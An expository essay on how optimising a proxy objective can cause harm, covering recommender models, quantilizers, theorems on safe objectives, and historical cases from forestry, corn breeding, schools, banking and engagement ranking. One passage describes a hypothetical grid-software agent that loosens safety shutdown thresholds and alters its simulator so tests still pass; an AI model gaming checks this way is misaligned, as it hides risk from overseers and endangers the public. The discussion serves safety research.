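Neth argues that compactness is a poor guide to when maximising a proxy does harm. The condition is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough. In the example with happiness and beauty, floors of zero leave a total of 4.25. That is worse than starting with 3 of each but slightly better than starting with 2 of each, and compactness holds in both cases.

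It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. One could convert the sum of happiness and beauty to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks the states. The machine would make the same choices and the person would regret them just as much, but the set would no longer be compact.

Neth proposes two other conditions. One is Minimal Balance, which requires that in every possible state with the highest true utility, at least one attribute left out of the objective is above its minimum value. If this condition holds, the first theorem implies that full optimisation doesn't reach any of those states, though it may still improve on the starting point.

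Actual Balance is a stricter condition. It requires that some attribute missing from the objective starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Full optimisation then leaves the person worse off than if the machine had done nothing. Neth's example is a university department that measures its research by counting papers. If its papers have some significance today, and no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing it, maximising the count eventually does more harm than good.

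Both conditions are easier to accept than compactness because they don't require exact amounts of utility. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse. It is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The recommender in the table fails it, since a state with 5.8 units of each of the other three attributes and no well-being would total 17.3, more than the original 16. Optimisation still lowers the total to 14.1, because it removes diversity as well. A looser condition would cover this case by requiring only that the starting state be better than every state in which all the missing attributes are at their floors.

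Neth also measures the loss in two ways. The recommender ends 5.9 below the best possible total, which is the most it would be worth giving up to find and maximise the true objective instead of the proxy. It ends 1.9 below its starting total, a loss the designers would have avoided by leaving the system alone.

These results all concern the final state, so they don't show how soon a decline begins. They also assume that nothing else affects the attributes. Neth accepts that a machine with limited control over the world might never push every attribute left out of its objective to its minimum, but thinks it unwise to count on this.

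### Revising the proxy at intervals

The most direct remedy would forbid the machine to change any missing attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that with a suitable proxy, every gain in the proxy would then be an equal gain in true utility. The rule can make the machine useless, though. At the start of the table, diversity and well-being take up 98 of the 100 units of budget, and revenue and engagement already use the other 2, so the machine could improve nothing. (Penalties for side effects or for closing off options are softer versions of the same rule.)

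The person could also review the results at regular intervals and either keep the proxy, replace it or switch the machine off. Without further assumptions, even this doesn't help in the worst case, because the machine might destroy a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in the proxy, before the first review. The only guaranteed protection is to switch the machine off immediately.

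Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it lowers a missing attribute only as far as raising the proxy requires. They also assume diminishing returns in the utility and cost functions. The person then builds the proxy from the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. They prove that, close enough to the current state, any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility. If the machine can't leave that neighbourhood between reviews, true utility rises in each interval until the $J+1$ highest sensitivities are equal.

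In the recommender example, an attribute at level $s$ has a sensitivity of $1/(2s)$. At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two, so the designers' original proxy is the right one. Once all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1 and the designers should stop. Their mistake was to keep using the proxy after that point. A faster machine leaves the safe neighbourhood sooner, so it needs more frequent reviews.

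Stopping there doesn't always give the best possible state. The paper proves that the process converges to the best state if the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the machine holds all the others constant. For example, starting from 1, 1, 7 and 7, the machine could trade diversity for revenue in the first round, giving 5, 1, 5 and 7, a total of 18. In the second round, it would trade well-being for engagement, raising the total to 20.

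Neth objects that this procedure requires the designers to measure every attribute in every state, and to know how much each contributes to true utility there. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. In the recommender's second round, the designers have to add well-being to the proxy, although they left it out at first because it was so hard to measure.

Neth suggests a less demanding version called "chill optimization", in which people optimise the best proxy they have and stop when things seem to be getting worse overall. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, but that can be hard too, since harm may appear late or have some other cause. The machine must also let people switch it off or change its proxy, and institutions may have legal or political reasons to continue.

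### Quantilizers

A designer can also keep the proxy and limit how hard the machine pursues it. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed one way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). The designer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action and might describe what a sensible person would usually do. The designer then ranks the actions by expected proxy score and chooses a fraction $q$. The quantilizer draws an action at random from the top $q$ of the base distribution, keeping the actions' relative probabilities. At $q=1$ it follows the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

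Restricting the choice to a fraction $q$ can multiply the probability of any action by at most $1/q$. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(a)]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c(a)]$$

The bound holds even for harms the designer has never thought of, so it is useful for qualities that the objective leaves out.

Suppose a library has 1,000 purchasing plans that a sensible librarian would be equally likely to choose. One plan is to sell the manuscript collection and buy thrillers, and it would produce the most loans. A maximiser always chooses that plan. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ picks at random from the 100 plans that would produce the most loans, so it sells the manuscripts one time in a hundred, ten times as often as the librarian would. Its effective number of plans is 100, compared with 1 for the maximiser.

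The protection weakens with repetition. If the library made the same choice a hundred times, there would be a 63 per cent chance that it sold the manuscripts at least once.

A quantilizer's protection against harm depends on the base distribution being safe. In Wahi's five-output model, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ achieves an average true quality of 0.685 with proxy A, because it returns the excellent output c 60 per cent of the time and the overrated output e only 5 per cent. With proxy B, it always returns the worthless output a, which the base model produced half the time. The bound allows harm at up to ten times the base rate, so it gives no protection when that rate is one half.

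### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer must convey about human preferences to make an objective safe for a very capable agent to pursue. They consider consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them.

One definition of catastrophe compares a robot that moves at random with one that understands the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal. The first probably falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second may rearrange everything to suit its goal. A catastrophe is any result whose value is below a threshold set between the values of these two cases. In another example, an agent manages the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated tests. It loosens the safety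 thresholds that trigger shutdowns, so that outages become rarer, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both changes raise the score and make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

Their main theorem gives the minimum information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

$$I\ge\frac{1}{p}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here $V$ is the safety threshold, and $\varepsilon$ is the average true reward from competently pursuing the best goal chosen without knowledge of human preferences, plus half its standard deviation. The divergence is between two coins that land heads with probabilities $V$ and $\varepsilon$, and it grows with the information needed to identify a safe outcome. The number $p$ is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If $p$ is small, most safe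 outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to specify many alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. This conclusion depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. With a threshold of 0.5 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. Even if $p$ were one in a billion, the minimum would be only 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. For the divergence alone to reach a terabyte, $\varepsilon$ would have to be around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. An $\varepsilon$ that small isn't absurd if outcomes are long, detailed histories and nearly all of them are worthless noise, but the theorem doesn't establish either condition.

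A more important limitation is the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns people dislike one blackout learns nothing about whether they would dislike another. In a second theorem, the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. How much the result matters in practice depends on these, because developers train reward models on human feedback so that the models will generalise.

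The theorem also concerns an objective that the designer fixes in advance and never updates. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective from modern industrial development. But they acknowledge that developers often train a system for a limited time and then deploy it with frozen parameters, and that such a system isn't explicitly optimising an objective during use. It is an open question whether it might behave as though it were.

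### Limiting capability

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. In their setup, a KL penalty keeps the agent close to the best behaviour available without any knowledge of the environment or human preferences. Given any positive amount of information about those preferences, there is a proxy and a penalty strength with which the agent does better than that uninformed behaviour. The theorem requires finite sets of outcomes and policies, and some chance that policies that look equally good without this knowledge differ in their true value.

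A very strong penalty lets the agent shift its choices only slightly towards those with a higher proxy score. A slight shift raises true value whenever the proxy and the true value are positively correlated among the initial choices. This holds even if the proxy is badly wrong about extreme outcomes, because the agent hardly ever reaches them. The theorem proves only that a suitable penalty exists. It gives no method for finding the right strength, and the improvement might be tiny.

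How far a developer can safely relax the penalty depends on the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on earlier proofs about selecting the top fraction of candidates by proxy score, much as a quantilizer does. If extreme merit is more common than extreme error, stricter selection continues to help. If extreme error is more common, the highest scores come mostly from error, and stricter selection becomes useless or harmful. The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions.

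Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't know in advance whether optimising a proxy will be harmful or benign, because they can't write down the true goal. They consider harm a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since a proxy leaves so many dimensions free, and they call for a limit on optimisation. Developers could impose one by ending training early or by using models with less capacity. The uncertainty supports caution, but it gives weaker support to the claim that harm is the default, because unknown errors might also be benign. It also makes the limit hard to set, since a developer who doesn't know when optimisation turns harmful can't tell whether a safety margin is large enough.

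## Historical cases: forests, crops, schools and banks

The machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model optimises its proxy until every quality the proxy omits falls to its minimum. Human institutions usually stop sooner, because money runs out, conditions change or somebody objects. Foresters, seed companies, schools and banks have still all simplified complex systems to raise one measure. They gained from doing so, but lost variety that some of them later needed.

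These cases are famous because something went wrong. Suppose a thousand farming districts each switch to one high-yielding crop variety, and fifty later lose a harvest to disease. A historian who wrote about those fifty would find the same sequence every time. Readers wouldn't learn that the other 950 kept their higher yields, or how many districts with mixed crops also lost a harvest. Histories of failure can show that a mechanism exists and how one step leads to the next. Finding out how often simplification ends badly, or whether its harms outweigh its benefits, would require counting the successes too.

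### German forests planted for timber

In the late eighteenth century, German officials judged forests by how much timber they would yield. To get more, they replaced tangled natural woodland with even rows of a single species. The American political scientist James C. Scott used this as an early example in *Seeing Like a State*, his 1998 book on ambitious schemes that failed.

Timber yields rose, and foresters elsewhere copied the method, but after a few decades the new forests began to wither. According to a book review's summary of Scott's account, reproduced in Free Market Alternative's *How central planning ruined forests* (2025), the soil's fertility had depended on a web of species and processes that the officials had neglected.

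German foresters were also among the first to notice the damage and try to repair it. Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, quotes Scott's description of what they called "forest hygiene". They put up boxes for the birds that had nested in hollow trees, reintroduced several species of spider, and raised ant colonies, with schoolchildren tending the nests. The results were mixed, and the foresters kept planting a single species of conifer.

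Forest historians support parts of this story and complicate others. Oosthoek and Hölzl's *Managing Northern Europe's Forests* describes how Norway spruce and Scots pine retreated to northern Scandinavia after the last ice age, while mixed woodland became the main vegetation further south. Rows of spruce in lowland Germany were therefore a large change from what would have grown there unaided. But that comparison uses a baseline from about nine thousand years ago, and people had been cutting and grazing these woods long before officials counted the trees. Foresters also disagreed about single-species planting well before anyone used the term "biodiversity".

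German spruce has died on a large scale again in recent years, though not necessarily because of the same failure. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022) reprints part of a *Science* article about a couple who bought nearly 500 hectares of forest in 2002. They planned to sell the neatly arranged Norway spruces on one hillside, but within about four years the trees went from green and shady to gone, leaving brambles. The article names climate change as the trigger. Land and Climate Review's opinion piece *Climate crisis is exposing hard truths about commercial forestry* adds that even fairly intact forests now produce less wood, because stressed trees drop their leaves in summer.

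Uniform planting may have made the recent losses worse, but it can't be the whole cause if forests closer to their natural state are also suffering. To separate its effect from that of drought, researchers would need to compare spruce rows with mixed stands on similar soil through the same drought. The decline Scott describes, a few decades after the first planting, is better evidence against uniformity than a dieback two centuries later.

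### Holling and Meffe's pathology

In *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, Holling and Meffe (1996) argue that cases like these follow a common pattern. A manager picks one output, such as timber or fish, and replaces the natural processes that regulate it with artificial ones. Output rises and becomes steadier, and industries invest on the assumption that it will stay that way. Meanwhile, the loss of natural variation reduces the system's resilience, its ability to recover from shocks. The next shock then does more damage than it otherwise would have, and the people who depend on the output demand more control.

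Fire suppression is one example. Suppose each hectare of a forest gains a tonne of dead wood a year, and a small fire burns it off every ten years, so no fire has more than ten tonnes per hectare to burn. If crews put out every fire for sixty years, they stop six fires and succeed by their own measure, but the first fire that escapes them has sixty tonnes per hectare to burn.

Holling and Meffe propose a "Golden Rule" that managers should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation. In a fire-prone forest, that would mean letting some small fires burn.

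Cox describes a well-known argument against the thesis, that pursuing one target can preserve the other parts of a system if the target depends on them, as when the recommender's revenue depended on well-being. Much of the US Endangered Species Act relies on this idea, since protecting one species may require protecting its whole habitat. Ecologists have long disagreed about whether managing for a single species does enough for other species.

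The spruce budworm, an insect that eats conifer needles, provides another test. *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design*, by Clark, Jones and Holling, examined its competition with people for the use of Canadian forests. The thesis suggests that spraying could make outbreaks chronic, because the foliage it saves also feeds the next generation of budworm. Yet in New Brunswick a coalition of industry, government and university researchers has monitored budworm since 2014 and treated it before numbers could build up. The University of New Brunswick's *Spruce budworm and early intervention success* reports that the border with Quebec is now visible from the air, with heavy defoliation on the Quebec side and none visible in New Brunswick.

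The university has an interest in reporting success, and Holling and Meffe expect the trouble to come late, so trees that stay green for years don't refute their theory. But if every success counts as a delayed failure, no evidence could refute it. Cox tries to make the theory testable by splitting it into separate predictions, so that researchers could check whether variety fell, whether the system became more vulnerable, and whether managers responded with even more control.

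Cox also rejects the conclusion that smaller or private owners would avoid the problem. Private companies simplify forests for profit much as states do. Communities can also get stuck treating symptoms, and he cites irrigators in Colorado's San Luis Valley and fishers in the Dominican Republic as examples. In his view, every form of governance needs some control and simplification, and the practical question is how much and what kind.

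### Corn and the blight of 1970

American seed companies wanted hybrid corn seed that was cheap to produce and reliably pure. Hybrid seed comes from crossing two inbred lines, and the plants that bear the seed must not pollinate themselves. To prevent this, workers used to pull off the pollen-carrying tassels by hand. Breeders then found a trait, Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, that stopped plants from producing fertile pollen. Corn inherits its cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, from the mother plant, so breeders could combine the Texas type with many different lines and do without the hand labour.

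By 1970 the Texas type was used to produce most of the hybrid seed that farmers planted, according to *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024). The plant pathologist Jerald Pataky calls the corn crop "nearly uniformly susceptible" to the blight that followed, and traces this to a series of changes that each solved a production problem.

Someone looking for variety could easily have missed the danger. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* quotes a statement from the spring of 1970 in which the Illinois scientist Art Hooker observed that breeders were using many different inbred lines, so the hybrids did vary genetically. But they shared the same cytoplasm. If ten hybrids had equal market shares and nine carried Texas cytoplasm, the effective number of hybrids would be 10, but the effective number of cytoplasms would be only 1.4.

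*The Corn Blight Problem* (Bauer) explains that southern corn leaf blight was a minor disease in the United States until 1969. A new form of the fungus, race T, then spread in corn with Texas cytoplasm, and in 1970 it reached fields from Florida to Minnesota. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) puts the loss at 15 per cent of the crop and 1 billion dollars, while the 2024 article estimates about 16 per cent, or 8 billion dollars in today's money.

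There had been warnings. Bruns writes that scientists discovered the mutation in the Philippines in 1961. In Wisconsin, researchers noticed that the female plants in seed fields, which had Texas cytoplasm, were badly blighted while the males were almost healthy. They planted pairs of inbreds that were genetically identical except for the cytoplasm, and only those with the Texas type were susceptible. The University of Wisconsin (2025) describes this in its history of yellow leaf blight, another corn disease, and considers it the first sign of what was coming. Don Duvick, the chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer, said in *Crop seeds, part 1* (Heistad, 1984) that breeders hadn't known the trait made plants susceptible to southern corn leaf blight.

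The Wisconsin planting is unusually strong evidence for a historical case because it isolates the shared trait. The size of the national loss is less certain. Pataky's figure of 16 per cent compares the average yield in 1970 with that of 1969, and weather also changes from year to year. Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012) rejects weather as a rival explanation, though it quotes the agricultural economist Darrel Good, who thought blight caused the fall but found its effect hard to quantify relative to that of weather. Yields had also fallen further in some other years.

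The epidemic lasted a single season. Seed producers switched to other stocks, and workers again had to remove the tassels by hand. The resulting hybrids didn't perform as well as the earlier ones, according to North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*, but they resisted the disease. Almost all the plants in farmers' fields had shared one trait, but breeders still had seed without it, so the country could undo the narrowing within a year.

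### Teaching time under No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in the United States in 2002, required schools to test students in reading and mathematics every year in grades three to eight and once in high school. Schools that missed their targets faced sanctions, as CBS News' *Schools Boost Focus On Math And Reading* explains. The simplest way to raise scores in these two subjects was to spend more of the week teaching them.

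Five years later, the Center on Education Policy, a research group in Washington, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 349 school districts about this (Klein, 2007, in *Survey*). According to a summary by NAESP, the elementary school principals' association, 62 per cent of the districts had increased the time that elementary schools spent on tested subjects, and 44 per cent had cut time from science, social studies, art and music, physical education, lunch or recess.

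The Center on Education Policy's later analysis reports an average increase of 43 per cent, and Youth Today's *Choices, Changes and Challenges* (2007) reports an average cut of 31 per cent. Each average covers only the districts that reported that change. Schools typically added at least 75 minutes a week and often twice that, according to Manzo (2008). English gained time in 58 per cent of all districts and mathematics in 45 per cent. Social studies lost time in 36 per cent, science in 28 per cent, and art and music in 16 per cent, as *NCLB directs teachings time* reports.

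This is roughly what Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model would predict, since schools moved effort towards the tasks that counted. But they stopped far short of dropping the others. Suppose a school gives 40 per cent of its lessons to reading, 25 to mathematics, 15 each to science and social studies, and 5 to art. The effective number of subjects is 4.2. If the school then cuts each of the last three subjects by 30 per cent and divides that time between reading and mathematics in proportion to their existing shares, the effective number falls to 3.7 and pupils learn less science, but the school still teaches all five subjects.

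More than half of the districts reported no significant cut. The shift was far less common among older pupils. According to Youth Today's summary, only about 20 per cent of middle schools gained time for English and mathematics. Even the districts that reported cuts may not have made them in every school. An earlier survey by the same group became known for finding that 71 per cent of 299 districts had reduced other subjects, but Education Week's *Clarification* (2006) pointed out that the cuts were in some of a district's elementary schools, not all.

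The survey relied on districts' own reports of their timetables and had no comparison group of schools outside the law, so it can't rule out other reasons for the change. It also measured time rather than learning. Extra reading lessons might well help a child who couldn't otherwise follow a history book, and that could justify losing some variety. Neither the number of lessons nor the scores in the two tested subjects can show whether it did, because nobody tested what the child would have learned in the lessons that were cut.

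### Banks that diversified in the same way

In schools, each timetable lost its variety. Each bank can become more varied while banks as a group become more alike, as happened in the three towns that adopted the same library software.

*Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) applies ideas from ecology to the financial crisis that began in 2007. Before the crisis, each bank tried to earn good returns at low risk to itself, and spreading its money over many assets helped. But the banks spread it in similar ways. They borrowed more from financial markets, bought more structured credit (securities built from bundles of loans), and managed the risks with the same statistical models.

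To show why this matters, Haldane and May use a very simple model, which draws on work by Beale and colleagues. There are $N$ banks and $N$ kinds of asset whose values move independently. Each asset has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of falling so far that a bank holding nothing else would fail. If every bank holds a different asset, the probability that all of them fail is $\varepsilon^N$. If every bank holds an equal share of every asset, they all fail together or not at all, with probability

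$$P_{\text{all fail}}=\frac{N^N\varepsilon^N}{N!}$$

An example with two banks and two assets shows why this happens. Each asset is equally likely to end up worth anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other, and a bank fails if its holdings average less than 0.1. If each bank holds a different asset, both fail only when both values are below 0.1, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If each bank holds half of each asset, both fail whenever the two values add up to less than 0.2. On a graph of the two values, these cases form a triangle with two sides of 0.2, so their probability is half of 0.2 × 0.2, or 2 per cent.

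| | Each bank holds one asset | Both banks hold half of each |
|---|---|---|
| A particular bank fails | 10% | 2% |
| Exactly one bank fails | 18% | 0% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 2% |

Each bank has cut its own risk of failure to a fifth of its former level, but the risk that every bank fails has doubled. With five banks and the same $\varepsilon$, that risk rises 26-fold but is still only about 0.03 per cent.

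Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to lose all the banks than to lose one. If one failure costs 1 and a double failure costs $k$, separate portfolios have an expected cost of $0.18+0.01k$ and identical ones $0.02k$, so separate portfolios are better only when $k$ exceeds 18. For rarer shocks, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, $k$ would have to exceed 198. Such a large difference is conceivable, because an economy can absorb one failed bank fairly easily but struggles when many fail together. A bank that looks only at its own risk has no reason to consider $k$, so the choice falls to a regulator.

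The model leaves out loans between banks, through which one failure can cause others. With such links, frequent single failures are dangerous too, which favours diversification. *Systemic Risk Analysis of Multi-Layer Financial Network System* uses a later model that includes these links. It finds that total risk in the banking system rises when banks put more of their assets into a single market, and therefore recommends that banks diversify. The two results are compatible if banks can each hold a mixture of assets without all choosing the same mixture.

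The evidence that similarity contributed to the actual crisis is weak. Haldane and May tentatively compare banks, where assets had become more concentrated in the five largest firms over ten years, with hedge funds, where assets were less concentrated in the top five. The banks got into much more trouble. But concentration of assets in a few large banks isn't the same as similarity between their portfolios, and hedge funds differ from banks in many other ways.

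Haldane and May also describe several rival causes. Banks in Britain and the United States had been holding less and less capital relative to their assets for at least 150 years, so smaller losses could ruin them. Trading in complex derivatives had grown enormously. During the crisis, banks also hoarded cash instead of lending it to one another, which many consider the main way the trouble spread. Similar portfolios could have made all of these worse, since banks that hold the same assets need cash at the same time and push prices down further when they all sell.

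## Engagement ranking and its feedback loops

Foresters and school districts took years to change what they grew or taught. A website that ranks content by engagement (clicks, viewing time, purchases and other reactions it can count) may update its ranking every day, using data on choices that its earlier rankings influenced. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender lost diversity because its proxy didn't include diversity. A feedback loop can also move two items apart in the ranking even when they are equally good at attracting engagement.

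### How the loop works

Social networks, video services and online shops use recommender systems, which are programs that choose what each visitor sees. The program predicts how likely the visitor is to engage with each item and puts the items with the highest predictions at the top. Visitors look mostly at the top of a list, so an item's rank largely determines how many people see it. Only items that people see can collect clicks, and the site then trains the next version of the program on those clicks.

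Suppose a library's website recommends two new local histories, one about the canal and one about the mill. They are equally appealing, and one in ten people who notice either book clicks on it. Every visitor notices the first position on the page, but only one in five notices the second. The canal book happens to get the first click, so the site puts it on top. With 1,000 visitors a day, the canal book then gets about 100 daily clicks and the mill book about 20. A program that divides clicks by visitors will predict click rates of 10 per cent for the canal book and 2 per cent for the mill book, so it will leave them in the same order.

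The site could correct this by counting only the people who noticed each book. It would have to estimate that number, perhaps by swapping the two positions now and then. But correct counting isn't always enough. Suppose the page has room for only one book, and 60 per cent of visitors click on whichever they see. The program estimates each click rate as (clicks + 1)/(views + 2), so both books start at one half. If the first visitor sees the canal book and clicks, its estimate rises to two thirds. The program can then show the mill book only if the canal book's estimate falls back to one half, which happens when as many visitors have not clicked as have clicked. The chance that this never happens is $1-0.4/0.6$, or one third. In those cases nobody ever sees the mill book, so no data can correct its estimate of one half.

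### Retraining when tastes stay the same

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates how this kind of retraining affects a whole community. The paper uses "algorithmic confounding" to mean that a platform treats people's past choices as evidence of their tastes without accounting for what it recommended to them.

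Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items arrived in each round, and every user picked one item they hadn't picked before. The users knew on average 98 per cent of an item's value to them, but position also affected their choices. The tenth item on a list had to look more than six times as appealing as the first before a user would pick it. The simulation compared six recommenders. One ranked items by popularity, one matched items' attributes to each user, one used the choices of a user's friends, and one, called matrix factorisation, used patterns in who had chosen what. The other two were a random ranking and an ideal one that used each user's true tastes.

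To measure how alike people's choices became, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. If two users each picked ten items and share five, the overlap is 5/15, or one third. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so the researchers compared each result with the overlap under the ideal recommender.

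When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they were retrained after every round, all but the random one pushed the overlap above the ideal level, and it kept growing without a matching gain in value to users. Users who got less value than under the ideal recommender also tended to have the most excess overlap. Popularity ranking had the strongest effect on randomly paired users, and attribute matching had the weakest.

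These figures measure similarity between people, not whether any one person's choices became less varied. They also don't show that personalisation itself causes the problem. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the confounded data before retraining and found that this could raise the value to users while reducing the overlap. That suggests much of the excess overlap came from misreading the data.

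### When interest feeds on itself

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) drop the assumption that users' tastes are fixed. They use "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on a user's interest, and "filter bubble" for the system's selection of limited content. In their simulation, a user's interest in item $a$ at time $t$ is a number $\mu_t(a)$, positive for liking and negative for disliking. When the system shows the item, the user clicks with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu_t(a)})$. Clicking changes the interest by $\delta(a)$, and not clicking changes it by $-\delta(a)$.

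If $\delta$ is 0.01 and the interest is 1, the user clicks 73 per cent of the time, so the interest grows by about 0.005 on average each time the item appears. If the interest is −1, it falls by the same amount. Mild likes and dislikes therefore both tend to become stronger.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests strongly degenerate if their distance from the starting point grows without limit. They prove that interest in an item the system keeps showing is strongly degenerate if it moves in bounded steps and, once extreme enough in either direction, keeps drifting outwards by at least some fixed amount on average. Interest is weakly degenerate if it passes every limit at some time, even if it comes back. This happens, roughly, if interest above some threshold always has a chance of rising and interest below it always has a chance of falling.

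The weaker condition covers cases that few people would call an echo chamber. Jiang and colleagues drew $\delta$ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and they write that interest in every item goes to infinity. This can't be right for the roughly half of items with a negative $\delta$, where a click lowers interest, as when somebody tires of a song. Strong liking for these items fades and strong dislike softens, so in the long run interest usually stays within a few tenths of zero. It still counts as weakly degenerate, because an extremely long run of luck would eventually carry it past any limit.

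Items with a positive $\delta$ are enough to produce narrowing. When the system showed five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps, every recommender except a random one quickly settled on the five items in which the user's interest grew fastest. A recommender with exact data on the user's current interests narrowed them faster than the two that learned from clicks. Adding a little random noise to that recommender sped up the narrowing, because the noise helped it find items whose appeal grew faster, but larger amounts of noise slowed the narrowing down.

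Adding new items at a constant rate also helped. It stopped interests from running away under the random recommender and under the two that learned from clicks while also trying unfamiliar items, but not under the recommenders that always served the items they ranked highest.

In Jiang and colleagues' model, even random recommendations eventually produce extreme interests, because the way users respond to repetition reinforces their interests. The recommender can only speed up or slow down this process. Jiang and colleagues assume that users respond this way, so experiments are needed to test whether real interests behave as the model predicts.

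### Music Lab

Researchers who study popularity can usually observe only one history, so they can't tell whether a hit was bound to succeed. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this by running the same music market eight times in parallel. In two experiments, with 7,149 and 7,192 participants, visitors to a website could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. About 1,400 people in each experiment saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site assigned everyone else at random to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they also saw how many earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

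In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order with the download counts beside them. In the second, the site also sorted the songs by downloads. The figures below come from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009). The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when every song has the same number of downloads to nearly 1 when a single song has nearly all of them.

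| | Random order, with counts | Sorted by popularity, with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the top song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a middling song | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient across the eight worlds | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |

In the second experiment, the Gini coefficient was only 0.19 among people who saw no download counts. In both experiments, all eight worlds with counts were more unequal than the group without them.

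The worlds also differed in which songs became most popular. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average gap in a song's market share between two worlds, and it was larger than the gap between random halves of the group that saw no counts. The songs most popular among people choosing independently rarely did very badly, and the least popular rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Unpredictability was about 50 per cent higher in the second experiment than in the first. This increase is less certain ($p\approx0.06$), and the participants also differed, with women making up 36 per cent of the first group and 74 per cent of the second.

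Concentration within one world therefore doesn't imply that fewer futures were possible. If people choose independently between two equally good songs, each song gets about half the downloads every time, so the effective number of songs is 2 but there is essentially only one possible chart. If early luck decides which song takes 90 per cent, the effective number of songs in any one world falls to 1.4, but there are two equally likely charts. Listeners get less variety once the market has settled, even though more outcomes were possible at the start.

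Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 people, most of them older, and found a similar level of inequality. Unpredictability seemed lower this time. They suspect this is because participants who saw the counts listened to an average of 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 before, so good songs were less likely to be missed.

*Leading the Herd Astray* tested whether false popularity could make songs truly popular. In an experiment with 12,207 participants, the researchers reversed the songs' popularity rankings, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

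Music Lab provides unusually good causal evidence that displaying items' popularity and ranking by it concentrates people's choices. However, everyone in a world saw the same download counts. A commercial recommender usually predicts separately for each person, which could spread attention across more items overall even if each person sees a narrower selection.

### What ranking does to supply

On a real platform, narrowing can affect the content the system shows, the content people consume, or their preferences (what they would choose if they could see everything). A feed might show someone ten kinds of video while they watch only two, and someone who watches only cookery videos because nothing else appears may still want documentaries.

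The best-known test of how ranking affects what people see took place around the 2020 US election. A team of academics and Meta employees, led by Andrew Guess, randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a reverse chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. On Facebook, people with the chronological feed saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so ranking had narrowed what they saw in this respect. But they also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and they spent much less time on the platforms.

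The team reported in 2023 that it had found no significant change in political polarisation or knowledge over three months. In a companion experiment with more than 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that people saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and none of the eight attitudes they measured changed detectably.

These results weaken the claim that a narrower feed quickly produces narrower opinions. They are weaker evidence about the effects of long exposure, since the participants had used ranked feeds for years before the experiment. The experiment also changed only the participants' own feeds, so the people they followed were still writing for an audience that ranking had selected.

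Ranking can also change the kind of content people see without making it less varied. In a Twitter experiment that Smitha Milli and colleagues published in 2025, engagement ranking showed people more angry and hostile political posts than a chronological feed did. Users didn't prefer the political posts it selected, which suggests that engagement was a poor proxy for what they wanted.

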